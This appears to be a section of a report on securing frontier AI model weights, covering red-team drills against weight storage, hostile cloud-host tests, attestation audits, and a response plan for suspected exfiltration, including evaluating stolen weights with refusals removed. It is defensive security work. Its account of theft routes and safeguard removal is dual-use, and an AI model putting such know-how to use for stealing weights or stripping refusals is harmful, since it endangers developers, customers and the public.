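For the first test, the developer registers a file of random numbers as if it were a new model. The file then passes through the same storage, staging servers, backups and repair process as real weights. One team starts with an outsider's access, another with an engineer's account and a third with an AI agent's credentials. Only a few managers know about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real theft. The eight-hour limit is half the time a thief would need to steal the flagship model through all 20 regions at once.

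The developer can roughly estimate how many unlisted copies the auditors missed by hiding harmless files for them to find. If the auditors find 18 of 20 hidden files, or 90 percent, and also find nine real unlisted copies, there were probably about ten real copies, so about one is still undiscovered. This estimate of missed copies is too low if the planted files were easier to find than the real ones.

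The attestation check covers a week of key releases, about 20,000 for this fleet. Even one unexplained release fails the check, because one key is enough to decrypt a copied file. Inspectors also compare some chips with the list, in case somebody forged an attestation.

To run the hostile host drill, the developer needs the cloud company's permission or a copy of the company's setup on its own machines. The testers get everything the host would have, including the hypervisor, access to the building, the entry records and control of any software egress limit. They try to start the dummy model on a server that isn't on the approved list, or to read the model from memory. Because of the TEE.fail attack, the developer should expect to fail this drill on current chips if the testers may open the servers. It then has to stop using that host or state in its security policy that its protection doesn't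 cover the host's own staff.

The second half of the drill covers the commercial effects of cutting off a cloud. If each of the three clouds serves a third of the traffic, cutting one off increases the load on each of the other two by 50 percent. The developer can send less important requests to the small model, but some customers will lose service. If management wouldn't accept that in a real emergency, the power to withdraw the keys gives little protection.

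Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Ten testers working for a month can disprove an SL4 claim by breaking in, but if they fail, that is little evidence that an intelligence service with years to prepare would fail too. SL5, the top level, has no standard test yet. The MATS research program's mentor page, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, lists attack-testing frameworks for SL5 among the group's current work.

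### When a copy may have leaked

Suppose the flagship's monitors show that the 20 regions have sent out 60 GB more since yesterday than answers and operations traffic can explain. That could be 30 percent of a compressed copy of the weights. A thief probably can't run the model without the rest, so the first job is to stop the transfer.

The person on duty should cut outbound links in every region that holds the same weights, even if only one looks suspicious. This costs about $2.3 million an hour in lost sales, or about $18 million over eight hours. The developer should accept that cost in advance, because an engineer who has to wake three executives for approval will wait for better evidence.

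The servers should stay switched on, since a restart erases whatever the intruder left in memory. Investigators copy the memory and logs to an isolated system. The memory copies contain weights and customers' data, so they go into the inventory under the flagship's rules. If the host is a suspect, the developer should secure its own records before asking for the host's.

Next, the investigators try to establish from file sizes, key releases and access logs whether the thief took the served model, a checkpoint or an adapter. If the copy turns up, a watermark can identify the region it was stolen from. If the thief took only an encrypted file and the key is still safe, destroying every copy of that key makes the file useless. If the thief took unencrypted weights, new keys protect only the remaining copies.

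The developer then warns those who can still limit the damage, including the cloud hosts, customers whose private examples were used to train a stolen adapter, and other developers that use the same flawed software. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that US law require developers to report stolen weights to a government agency within 15 days of discovery, but existing laws and contracts may set other deadlines.

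Finally, the developer has to work out what the thief can do now. Sixteen accelerators would be enough to run one replica of the flagship and produce about 100 million tokens a day. The developer should test the stolen version as the thief would use it, with its refusals removed and with current agent software, and compare it with the best downloadable models. It should also look for ways the stolen weights could help someone attack its newer models.

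The answer may change who gets access to the model. If the developer had limited it to selected partners because of its hacking ability, that restriction no longer keeps the ability from the thief, and more defenders may need the model quickly. The developer should repeat the assessment every few months because training methods keep improving.
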